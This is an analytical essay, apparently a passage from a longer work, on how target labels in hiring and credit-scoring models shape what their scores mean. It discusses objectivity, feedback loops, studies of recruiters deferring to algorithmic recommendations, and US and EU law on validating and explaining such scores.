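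The scores also separate safer borrowers from riskier ones. In Fair Isaac's research, among people with no late payments on file, 0.5 per cent of the safest tenth went bad within two years, compared with 19.7 per cent of the riskiest tenth. Among people who had been late before, the share ranged from 5.7 to 92.9 per cent. Differences this large would remain under most reasonable changes to the threshold. Fishelson-Holstine adds that lenders who switch from human judgement to scoring typically cut their losses by 20 to 30 per cent without accepting fewer people. These figures come from a company that sells scores, but even Herrine, a critic, calls credit reporting the least discriminatory form of underwriting in history.

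A lender can reasonably treat a low score as a warning that people with similar records often failed to repay, on the kinds of loans and at the prices they had, but not as a measure of character. The label "bad" covers both borrowers who lost a job and borrowers who never meant to pay. Herrine notes that some employers and licensing bodies check applicants' credit reports, and finds no good evidence that the reports help predict how people will work.

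A record without defaults doesn't show that a loan was good for the borrower. Someone who makes every payment by selling their car and borrowing from relatives will appear in the lender's data as a good borrower. The UK rules that Miller quotes require lenders to consider both the risk that the customer won't make the payments on time and the risk to the customer of not being able to make them. To judge the second risk, a lender has to estimate how much money the customer has left after essential spending.

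## Why do such labels pass as objective?

Two clerks who look up the same account will agree on whether the borrower was ever 90 days behind, so the label is objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on who records it. People who call a credit score objective often also mean that it correctly shows who is creditworthy, which the clerks' agreement can't establish.

### Three meanings of "objective"

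The word "objective" has many meanings, and three of them explain much of the confusion about labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* starts with faithfulness to the facts, which a label has if it correctly describes what its name refers to. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, describes the other two. The second is freedom from discretion, which a label has if everyone who follows the procedure gets the same result, as in marking a multiple-choice test. The third is agreement among observers who each use their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as an example of a measurement that doesn't depend on who makes it, but the figure of 324 metres still relies on conventions about units and instruments.

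A label can have one of these properties without the others. Anyone who marks a test with the same answer key will get the same score, even if the key contains a mistake. Douglas adds that rules remove personal judgement from a process but not values, since someone has to decide which information counts and where to set the threshold. Observers may also agree because they share a bias. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they are a varied group and no fixed procedure pushed them towards the same answer.

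The program at St George's used the same arithmetic for every applicant, with no discretion, and its scores agreed closely with the panel's. It still gave people worse scores for having a non-European name, which has nothing to do with how good a doctor someone will be.

### Why people came to trust rules

*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces how scientists came to want judgement removed from their work. It studies scientific atlases, the books of standard images from which people learn to recognise organs, plants or fossils. Early atlas makers were proud of the judgement needed to choose a typical specimen. In the later nineteenth century, many began to fear that their judgement would distort the image, so they turned to photographs and other mechanically produced images.

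The photographs were often worse likenesses than drawings, since many were blurred and most had no colour. One atlas maker, Christeller, preferred crudely coloured photographs to drawings, and left the torn edges of tissue samples visible as a sign of objectivity. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity, and write that "nonintervention, not verisimilitude" was central to it. An employer who labels staff by months in the job, instead of asking their managers, makes a similar trade-off. The figure leaves out most of what the managers know, but no manager can adjust it to help a favourite.

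In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Porter (1996) explains why organisations accept this trade. He argues that people insist on impersonal rules where they don't trust each other. For example, nobody has found a formula for how much tax each person fairly owes. But if the authorities asked people for a fair share, they would dwell on their hardships, and if experts set each bill by judgement, taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Strict rules avoid both problems, even though they don't measure fairness.

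Two sets of rules can also conflict. In the 1930s and 1940s, the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through flood control, the Corps's job, or through irrigation, the Bureau's. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Both could point to a calculation, but the answer depended on whose method one used, much as who counts as the best worker at the call centre depends on which column one reads.

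Distrust is often a good reason to want rules. The HR staff at MultiCo turned to an algorithm because they worried about managers' biases, and a rule at least treats everyone the same way. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter says that rule-bound rigour enforces "a kind of equality", since nobody can get special treatment.

But a rule also repeats its mistakes. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), a blog post about Porter's book *Trust in Numbers*, quotes a passage on nineteenth-century British actuaries, who feared that uniform rules of calculation might yield "uniform errors". An applicant whom one manager unfairly rejects may do well with another whose prejudices differ, but not if both rely on the same flawed score.

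### The appeal of a clear target

Predictive models seem more objective than ordinary rules. A rule such as a minimum income may have only a vague purpose, and often nobody checks whether it achieves that purpose. Wang and colleagues describe the promise of predictive models as "objectivity in the form of a clear target variable". The goal is explicit, the data determine the rule, and anyone can count how often the predictions come true, so policymakers no longer seem to be defending their own opinions.

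People disagree about what counts as a good employee, and an employer's decisions affect how well its staff do. Hiring therefore differs from deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since people agree about what counts as rain and carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Advocates of such models sometimes compare them to a weather forecast, and argue that many policy decisions are like the umbrella decision, which depends only on whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues looked for real decisions like this and found none.

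### How the choice drops out of sight

Suppose the call centre labels its former workers by whether they stayed for a year, and a vendor fits a model to these labels. The column is headed "stayed 12 months". The vendor changes this to "successful hire" in its report, and the recruiter's screen shows the model's estimate as "candidate quality: 82". The number is an estimated 82 per cent chance of staying for a year, but without that explanation on the screen, it looks like a grade to the recruiter. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because each new name is shorter or easier to understand than the one before.

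*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where an algorithm recommends candidates to the portal's recruiters, who then contact them about vacancies. Jobindex doesn't learn whom the companies hire, so it trained the algorithm on candidates' feedback on the jobs recruiters had suggested to them. In the study's data, 15 per cent of the people contacted responded positively, 14 per cent negatively and 71 per cent not at all. Recruiters see a list of recommended candidates, but the label used to train the algorithm records whether people liked the job rather than whether they would be good at it.

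Turning a quality into a number also removes the circumstances behind it. *Algorithmic Legal Metrics* (Burk, 2021) gives the example of credit scoring, where a late payment gets much the same weight whether the cause was carelessness or a misdirected letter. Borrowers have almost no way to add an explanation, and usually the most they can do is persuade the lender not to report the late payment. According to Burk, the number looks more authoritative because it hides the assumptions and discretion behind it.

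The vendor will also tell the call centre how accurate the model is. Wang and colleagues cite published figures for HireVue's models, which distinguish a better class of people from a worse one. Given one person drawn at random from each class, the models score the person from the better class higher 68 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the industry. The publication asserted that anything above 60 per cent meant that a model could tell the classes apart "fairly well", although chance alone would give 50. Wang and colleagues object that the publication gave no evidence for this standard. Even a figure of 100 per cent wouldn't show that the people in the better class do the job better.

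Fairness figures can have the same gap. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by comparing how often women and men were selected among qualified candidates. This sensibly avoids blaming a recruiter for the small number of women in a trade, but it takes the definition of "qualified" as given. If that definition wrongly excludes many women, a recruiter who treats the remaining candidates alike will still get a perfect result, and readers of the audit will see equal rates without learning about the excluded women. A model can pass a fairness test that relies on biased labels in the same way.

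When an employer buys a model, the people who use its scores may never meet the people who chose the label. A recruiter who wonders why staying for a year counts as success may have nobody to ask and find only sales material. Wang and colleagues examined eight widely used or consequential systems and found that developers typically claimed accuracy, fairness and efficiency. HireVue advertised "Fast. Fair. Flexible." on its front page, and the lender Upstart claimed that future versions of its model "will continue to be fair". Neither statement defines a good employee or a good borrower. Burk thinks an "illusion of objectivity" arises partly because a machine produces the score and the people responsible for it seem far away.

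A score can also mean something different in places unlike those its data came from. US courts use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to detain before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some of the places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A judge there sees that a defendant belongs to a high-risk group but not that the group's risk is much lower locally, and so detains too many people.

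### Scores that create their own evidence

Suppose two people with identical finances apply for a loan that requires a score of 600. One scores 601 and gets the loan, and the other scores 599 and is refused. Three years later, the first has 36 on-time payments on file and the second has none. The next lender has a good reason to prefer the first applicant, but neither file shows that this difference came from two points on an old score.

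Because of selective labels, the first lender never finds out whether it was wrong to refuse the second applicant either. Burk argues that credit scoring, which was meant to reduce bias in lending, ended up reinforcing class divisions, partly because the records often omit payments poorer people make.

A score can seem to predict performance even when it contains no information. In an invented example, a company gives 200 equally able recruits a score at random. Managers see the scores and give better training to the 100 recruits with high ones. A year later, 80 of the trained recruits get a good review, compared with 60 of the others, and the company concludes that high scorers are better workers. To find out whether the score predicts performance, the company would have to hide the scores from managers until the reviews were finished.

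People sometimes stop applying because of how a model scores them. Wang and colleagues describe a hiring model that evaluates one group poorly because few of its members are in the training data. If members of that group notice and stop applying, the next training set will contain even fewer of them.

Burk claims more broadly that metrics "create their own social facts". People who know what a credit score rewards can arrange their finances around it, and some programmes teach poorer borrowers to do so. Burk thinks transparency strengthens such effects, which is plausible because people can adapt only to rules they know about.

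Not every effect of this kind makes a score misleading. A borrower who starts paying on time to raise their score has become a better risk. The score becomes less informative when people can raise it without becoming more likely to repay.

Burk's further claim that algorithmic categories define a population rather than discover its features goes too far for credit. If a lender expects 5 per cent of a group to default and 20 per cent do, the prediction was wrong, even though the lender invented the group.

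### Do people treat scores as neutral?

Most employers keep a person in the process. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure from Resume Builder that only 21 per cent of companies reject applicants without human review. If reviewers treat a score as one opinion among several, they may catch its mistakes.

The researchers, mostly at the University of Washington, tested this with 528 people in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs for one job and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two belonged to one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. Separate raters had judged these four work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. The CVs indicated race through names and student or heritage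 associations, and all four main candidates were men.

Participants chose without help in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, though the researchers had set them in advance. These recommendations treated the two groups equally, mostly favoured one group, or favoured one group completely. To set the middle level, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates, then used either that bias or its reverse. Participants had to choose three people, so one group was always in the majority. The table shows the estimated chance of a white majority, based on 1,526 rounds.

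| Candidates the system recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

People followed the recommendations whether these favoured white or non-white candidates. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's. They followed it slightly less only when it recommended one group exclusively. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. For high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates when the system recommended only non-white candidates than when it made no recommendations.

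This is strong evidence that a recommendation can decide between similar candidates, but weaker evidence that people trust the system, because the candidates were about equally good and an undecided participant lost nothing by following the recommendation. The design also magnified mild deference, because when the system recommended both white candidates, anyone who accepted them already had a white majority. The participants were online volunteers paid for about 25 minutes' work, with roughly a minute for each qualified CV. The experiment doesn't show that a recruiter would take a clearly weaker candidate because a machine recommended them. But if biased recommendations settle thousands of close decisions, many people will lose interviews because of their race.

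Other research suggests that people are more sceptical. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. They also describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters showed signs of "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Participants from an online labour market in one study thought AI made fairer hiring decisions than people did, but applicants in another considered AI screening less fair.

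Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recruiter could look at the algorithm's recommendations or skip them and search a CV database. The database held more than 180,000 CVs and hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. Recruiters who searched on their own produced lists that were fairer in terms of gender than the algorithm's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people themselves.

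These recruiters clearly did more than approve what the algorithm gave them. But they chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the fairest lists may partly reflect the kinds of jobs. They also had a search tool and could add people, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had five CVs and a time limit. That may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

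### Trust in a score and belief in its label

People can override a score without questioning its label. The sales manager at MultiCo objected to one result, a match score of 30 per cent for an intern the manager wanted to hire. The managers who complained of "cloning people" came closer to objecting to the definition of a good applicant, but only after the tool had begun to reject people.

Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Kaya and Bogers tested whether users know or care what a score predicts. The recommendations in Wilson and colleagues' University of Washington experiment had no target variable, because the researchers set how often each race would appear. Kaya and Bogers compared the lists that recruiters produced but didn't ask what the recruiters thought the algorithm had learned. Experiments have shown that recommendations can sway people and that how much people trust them varies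 with the setting.

The evidence that people mistake a label for the quality it stands for comes mainly from individual cases. At MultiCo, for example, HR managers assumed that the traits of employees with top appraisal scores were what made people successful. A researcher could test this more directly by giving two groups of recruiters the same CVs and scores, with the scores headed "candidate quality" for one group and "estimated chance of staying for a year" for the other. If the second group went against them more often, the label's name would explain some of the first group's trust in the scores.

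## What do employment and credit laws require of the label?

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted with three other federal bodies, don't accept a test's name, its reputation or the seller's promotional material as evidence that it is valid. Under this rule, a "candidate quality" score of 82 isn't evidence of an applicant's quality until someone shows what the score predicts. Employers have to show this only if the test puts a race, sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage. In 2026, the federal government moved to abolish the Guidelines.

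Laws on hiring and credit models can regulate the label, the inputs, the outcomes for different groups or the explanation a rejected applicant receives. Few deal with the label directly.

### Harm, justification and alternative

Duke Power, a US electricity company, required applicants for some jobs to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was closely related to job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if the company had not meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of violation disparate impact, and in 1991 Congress amended the statute to include rules for proving it.

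A case has three steps. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice harms a protected group. Under the Guidelines' rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of harm. In the two-group example, where a rater wrongly marked down 20 able people, the model picked 50 from the first group and 30 from the second. The ratio is 60 per cent, so the employer has to justify the model. This step depends only on outcomes, not on whether the labels are biased.

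The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The label matters most at this step. Barocas and Selbst say a court should first ask whether the trait the employer seeks is related to the job, and only then whether the model predicts it. An employer that chose an irrelevant target would lose on the first question, however accurate its model. Courts have disagreed about how strict to be on the second question, but none expects perfect predictions.

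If the employer succeeds, the other side can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that does less harm. A model trained on a different label could be such a practice, but an applicant who doesn't know what the employer's model predicts will find it hard to propose a better label.

### Validation against a biased rating

The Guidelines accept several kinds of evidence that a test is job-related. In a criterion-related study, the employer shows that scores predict important parts of job performance, or at least correlate with them. In a construct study, the employer has to show that the test measures a trait such as honesty, and that people with more of this trait do important parts of the job better. Barocas and Selbst think most models built from past data would need one of these two kinds of study, because the models don't directly test the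 skills used in the job.

A criterion-related study normally has to find a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With n workers, this takes a correlation of roughly 1.96/√n, which is 0.10 for 400 workers but only 0.02 for 10,000. A score with a correlation of 0.02 explains 0.04 per cent of the variance in performance. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they say employers should expect close review if a study combines a large sample, a low correlation and a large harm to some group.

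The study compares the scores with what the Guidelines call a criterion measure. If a company trained its model on supervisors' ratings, it may use more of the same ratings as the criterion. The model in the two-group example would then pass with a correlation of 1. It would also pass the fairness check in the Guidelines, which looks for groups that score lower on the test without doing worse on the measure of performance. The second group does worse on both because they contain the same rater's mistakes.

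The drafters saw this danger, and the EEOC's text sets conditions for the criterion measure itself, which must represent important duties, behaviour or results. The employer should consider possible bias when choosing and applying the measure, and should carefully develop supervisors' rating methods and instructions. Test scores must not influence the ratings. Freedom from bias is of "particular concern" when groups differ significantly on the measure, as they do in the example. An employer that followed these rules would therefore have to investigate the gap, but they include no method for doing so.

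An employer can use recorded outcomes such as production, errors, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis, as long as it shows that the measure matters in its business. The measure must still be free of bias, and bias is harder to notice in a lateness record that reflects long commutes than in an opinion.

The Guidelines also leave the problem of selective labels mostly unsolved. They call for a sample that resembles, as far as feasible, the people who normally apply, but they don't require an employer to hire anyone just to make a study possible.

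The Supreme Court has rejected a study partly because of its labels. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests by comparing the scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers. The supervisors had only a vague instruction to decide who did the better job. The Court objected that nobody could tell what standards they had used, or whether they had all used the same ones. The same objection would apply to many performance ratings that companies now use to train models.

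### The memo of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results will start making decisions by race. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The memo would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

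This reading would make almost any label easy to defend. Tests and other selection procedures would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, so an employer would not need to show that its scores correlate with anything. A company that trained a model on its managers' ratings could reply that managers usually know who works well. The person suing would have to prove that an alternative was just as effective, and would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable. When two definitions of a good employee are both defensible, it is nearly always debatable whether one is as effective as the other.

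The Office of Legal Counsel also complains about paperwork. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study and 25 for a construct study, which is a lot for a small company. But one of its examples of excessive detail is a full description of the criteria and of how the employer observed, recorded and evaluated them. For a hiring model, that item describes the label, and without it a court can't tell what the model treats as "good".

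The memo's argument is weakest on *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate and the Supreme Court still ruled against Duke Power. The memo argues that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That suspicion is reasonable, but the Court based its decision on the consequences of the practice, not the company's motives.

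Such memos guide federal agencies but do not bind courts, so applicants can still sue under the statute. But federal enforcement has changed considerably. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) reports that the EEOC's June 2026 enforcement plan puts intentional discrimination ahead of disparate impact. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026) has removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final repeal of its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not issued the final rule when the article appeared. The EEOC added that a repeal would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

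The Justice Department's memo on unintentional bias makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unequal results, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that stops testing saves money and avoids creating evidence against itself, but it may not learn that a label is biased until an applicant sues.

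### An audit that ignores validity

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of many automated hiring tools before employers use them. The auditor compares selection rates between the sexes and between racial and ethnic groups. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. For example, if 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

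The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't check whether the scores relate to the job. A tool that scored people at random would get ratios close to 1 if there were enough applicants. Employers must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but the law doesn't require the auditor to examine what the tool was trained to predict.

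### The Workday lawsuit

Many large employers screen applicants with software from Workday. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, and the lawsuit now has four named plaintiffs, who allege that the screening tools disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or disability. HR Dive reports that in 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

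On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled on which of the newer claims could continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin let the claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add it. At this stage a judge decides whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so Lin did not rule on whether they are true.

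Lin also allowed a disability claim about proxy features. The plaintiffs allege that the tools can detect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history, and screen people out because of them. Workday calls the claims false, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. The company says that its technology evaluates only job qualifications and doesn't make hiring decisions, and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

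The plaintiffs will have to challenge that last statement with other evidence, because in May a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, report that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.

The age claims may prove the most important. The Guidelines don't cover age, and the Office of Legal Counsel left age discrimination out of its memo. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age. If any of the disparate-impact claims reaches the stage where the tools must be justified, the court may have to examine what the scores predict. So far, the rulings have mostly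 concerned who can sue, under which laws and over which practices.

### Is an applicant's score a consumer report?

In another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, two job applicants claim that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). Eightfold scores applicants for large employers. The case was filed in a California state court and is now in federal court. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) also reports allegations that Eightfold compiled personal data without the necessary disclosures or consent and described applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert".

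*When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the scoring takes account of "hireability", similarity of culture, and comparisons with high-performing employees. Like MultiCo's match percentage, such a score depends partly on whom an employer already considers good. The firm thinks the case for calling a tool's output a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts, such as dates of employment, to judging a person's qualities. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests, however, that a vendor like Eightfold may not count as a consumer reporting agency, and that an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a person might apply.

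If the applicants win, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain the report and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also have mistakes corrected, such as a wrong job title, and their scores might rise. But the Act is mainly about the accuracy of information, so it would be much harder to dispute a score of 2 out of 5 on the ground that the employer's "high performers" were the wrong people to compare applicants with.

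### What Regulation B leaves to the lender

US credit law has an official definition of a sound scoring system, and the definition assumes that someone has already decided who is creditworthy. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, sets four conditions for a system to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound":

- The data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable period before.
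- The purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts and operating costs.
- The lender or developer must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate the system.
- Someone must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if it no longer predicts well.

The first of these conditions would probably exclude a label based on who has a bank account, like the one used in the East Africa model, because having an account is not the same as being creditworthy. A label based on missed payments can qualify whether the threshold is 60 days or 90, and whether the window is one year or three. The borrower with $350 a month to spare, who was "bad" under some of these definitions but not others, could get different labels from two systems that both meet the standard. The regulation also does not specify how a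 lender should classify applicants it refused.

The main legal effect of the status concerns age. A qualifying system can use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, as long as age doesn't count against anyone 62 or older. In any other system, which Regulation B calls "judgmental", a lender can consider age only to assess something else that bears on creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will continue after retirement. Neither kind of system can use race or sex.

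Applicants who are refused credit have a right to the specific main reasons, and a lender can't just tell them that their score was too low. "Too many recent late payments" would be acceptable. Such reasons identify the inputs that hurt the applicant, but not the outcome the model was predicting.

Federal policy on disparate impact in lending has moved in the same direction as in employment. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Justice Department presents the June memo as a step towards carrying out the order, though the memo interprets only Title VII. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. An agency can't overturn that ruling,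 so a mortgage applicant has a firmer basis for such a claim than someone who applies for a credit card.

### Europe's rules for training data

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closer to regulating the label than any of these US rules except the Guidelines. It classes most systems that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases, and their duties also cover how they label the data and what they assume the data measure. They must state in the technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise and why they made the main design choices.

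A developer that trained a hiring model on appraisal scores would therefore have to document its assumption that the scores represent good performance, and an inspector could ask why it assumed this. But the Act doesn't require a validity study or a minimum correlation, and developers of hiring and credit systems can generally assess their own compliance. The documentation is for the authorities, so a rejected applicant may never see it.

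These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

EU data protection law already gives people some rights over scores. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could avoid the rules on automated decisions because the bank made the decision, and the bank would lack the information needed to explain the score.

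Workday's statement that its tools don't make hiring decisions resembles SCHUFA's argument, though the US case depends on different laws. In the EU, a company can make such automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. There must also be safeguards, which normally include a right to have a human reconsider the decision. The SCHUFA ruling regulates how companies use a score, regardless of what the score predicts.

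An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. In 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach that result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

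A person could learn from such an explanation that two fewer late payments would have been enough. If the explanation stops there, they still won't know how the company defined a bad customer.

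## Should the label be improved, or the prediction given up?

Recruiters also judge applicants against some idea of a good applicant, and usually nobody writes it down. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) base the strongest defence of predictive models on this fact in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. When a sales manager hires someone, an outsider has to guess why, and the manager may not know either. The average hiring manager spends six seconds on a CV, according to an eye-tracking study they cite. If a model made the choice, the company's records can show that the company built it to predict revenue, and a court can ask whether that was a reasonable thing to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues call being able to ask this "a luxury". Barocas and Selbst are much more critical of such models, but they also see an opportunity in having to define a good applicant, because designers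 can consider how the definition affects protected groups before building the model.

The defence depends on someone being able to read the records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies keep the training data and everything else that went into a model, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also accept that a written target can be a bad one. A police force that ranks recruits by predicted arrests, for example, will hire fewer officers who get on well with the community. Writing the target down makes a bad definition easier to find, but someone still has to look for it and replace it.

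### Do models choose better than recruiters?

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two models with the recruiters at a Fortune 500 company, using 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on the written application, and 90 per cent of interviews didn't lead to a hire.

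The first model estimated each applicant's chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed, and picked the people with the highest estimates. The second also favoured applicants whose estimates were more uncertain. Suppose one applicant's estimated chance is 10 per cent, give or take 2 points, and another's is 8 per cent, give or take 6. The first model would pick the first applicant. The second would pick the other, whose chance could be as high as 14 per cent, and would then update its estimates from the result. It therefore explores kinds of applicants that the company has rarely interviewed.

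| Who chooses | Interviewees the company hires | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The models never actually chose anyone, so their hiring rates are estimates. The researchers inferred how an applicant without an interview would have done from similar applicants who had one. This works only if the recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. The company had assigned applications to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check this. If recruiters could see something the data left out, the strictest ones should have picked the best people, but their choices did no better than those of lenient recruiters.

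Li and colleagues define an applicant's quality as the likelihood of being hired, which means meeting the company's own criteria "(whatever that may be)" and accepting its offer. The models were therefore better than recruiters at predicting what the company's interviewers would decide. If the interviewers were prejudiced, a model could score well by predicting their prejudice. The label also treats a person who turned the company down for a better job the same as one who failed the interview.

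The researchers had few records of job performance. Among 180 employees with performance ratings, those who most resembled the recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get the top rating. The models' scores correlated weakly and positively with top ratings, though in some versions this could be due to chance. These results don't suggest that recruiters were passing up easy hires to find better workers, but the sample is tiny and the ratings are also opinions.

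*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a large company trained a model on four years of applications for software engineering jobs, with "received an offer" as the label. In randomly selected cases, the model's decision about whether to interview a candidate then overrode the human screeners' decision. The interviewers didn't know which candidates the model had chosen.

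Candidates selected only by the model were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates selected by both the model and the screeners. They were also 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came from less traditional candidates, such as people from non-elite colleges or without a referral. The model also increased hiring of women and racial minorities.

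Productivity on the job is better evidence than the offers alone, because it doesn't depend on the interviewers' decision in the same way. But the evidence covers one job in one location, and only people who passed the interviews. The interviews were mostly unstructured, and the finding that the model's candidates had better "cultural fit" comes from the interviewers' own assessments.

### Why a biased label sometimes does no harm

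Cowgill's result is surprising because a model trained on past offers seems bound to repeat past prejudice, as the program at St George's did. Cowgill attributes the result to inconsistent human screeners. A tired or distracted screener sometimes interviews someone they would normally reject, and the records then show how that person did.

In an invented example, 30 per cent of traditional applicants and 60 per cent of non-traditional ones would pass an interview. A screener sees 100 pairs, each with one traditional and one non-traditional applicant, and interviews one person from each pair. The records show only who got an offer.

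| Screener picks the non-traditional applicant | Offers to non-traditional applicants | Offers to traditional applicants | Whom the model then picks | Pass rate, screener | Pass rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times in 100 | 24 | 18 | Non-traditional | 42% | 60% |
| 20 times in 100 | 12 | 24 | Traditional | 36% | 30% |

The screener is biased in both rows. In the first, the screener's decisions are erratic enough for the model to learn that non-traditional applicants do better. In the second, the model learns the wrong pattern and applies it every time, so the company ends up worse off than with the screener. Cowgill points out that a model predicts past decisions most accurately when the screeners' bias was consistent, so a good fit to those decisions can be a bad sign.

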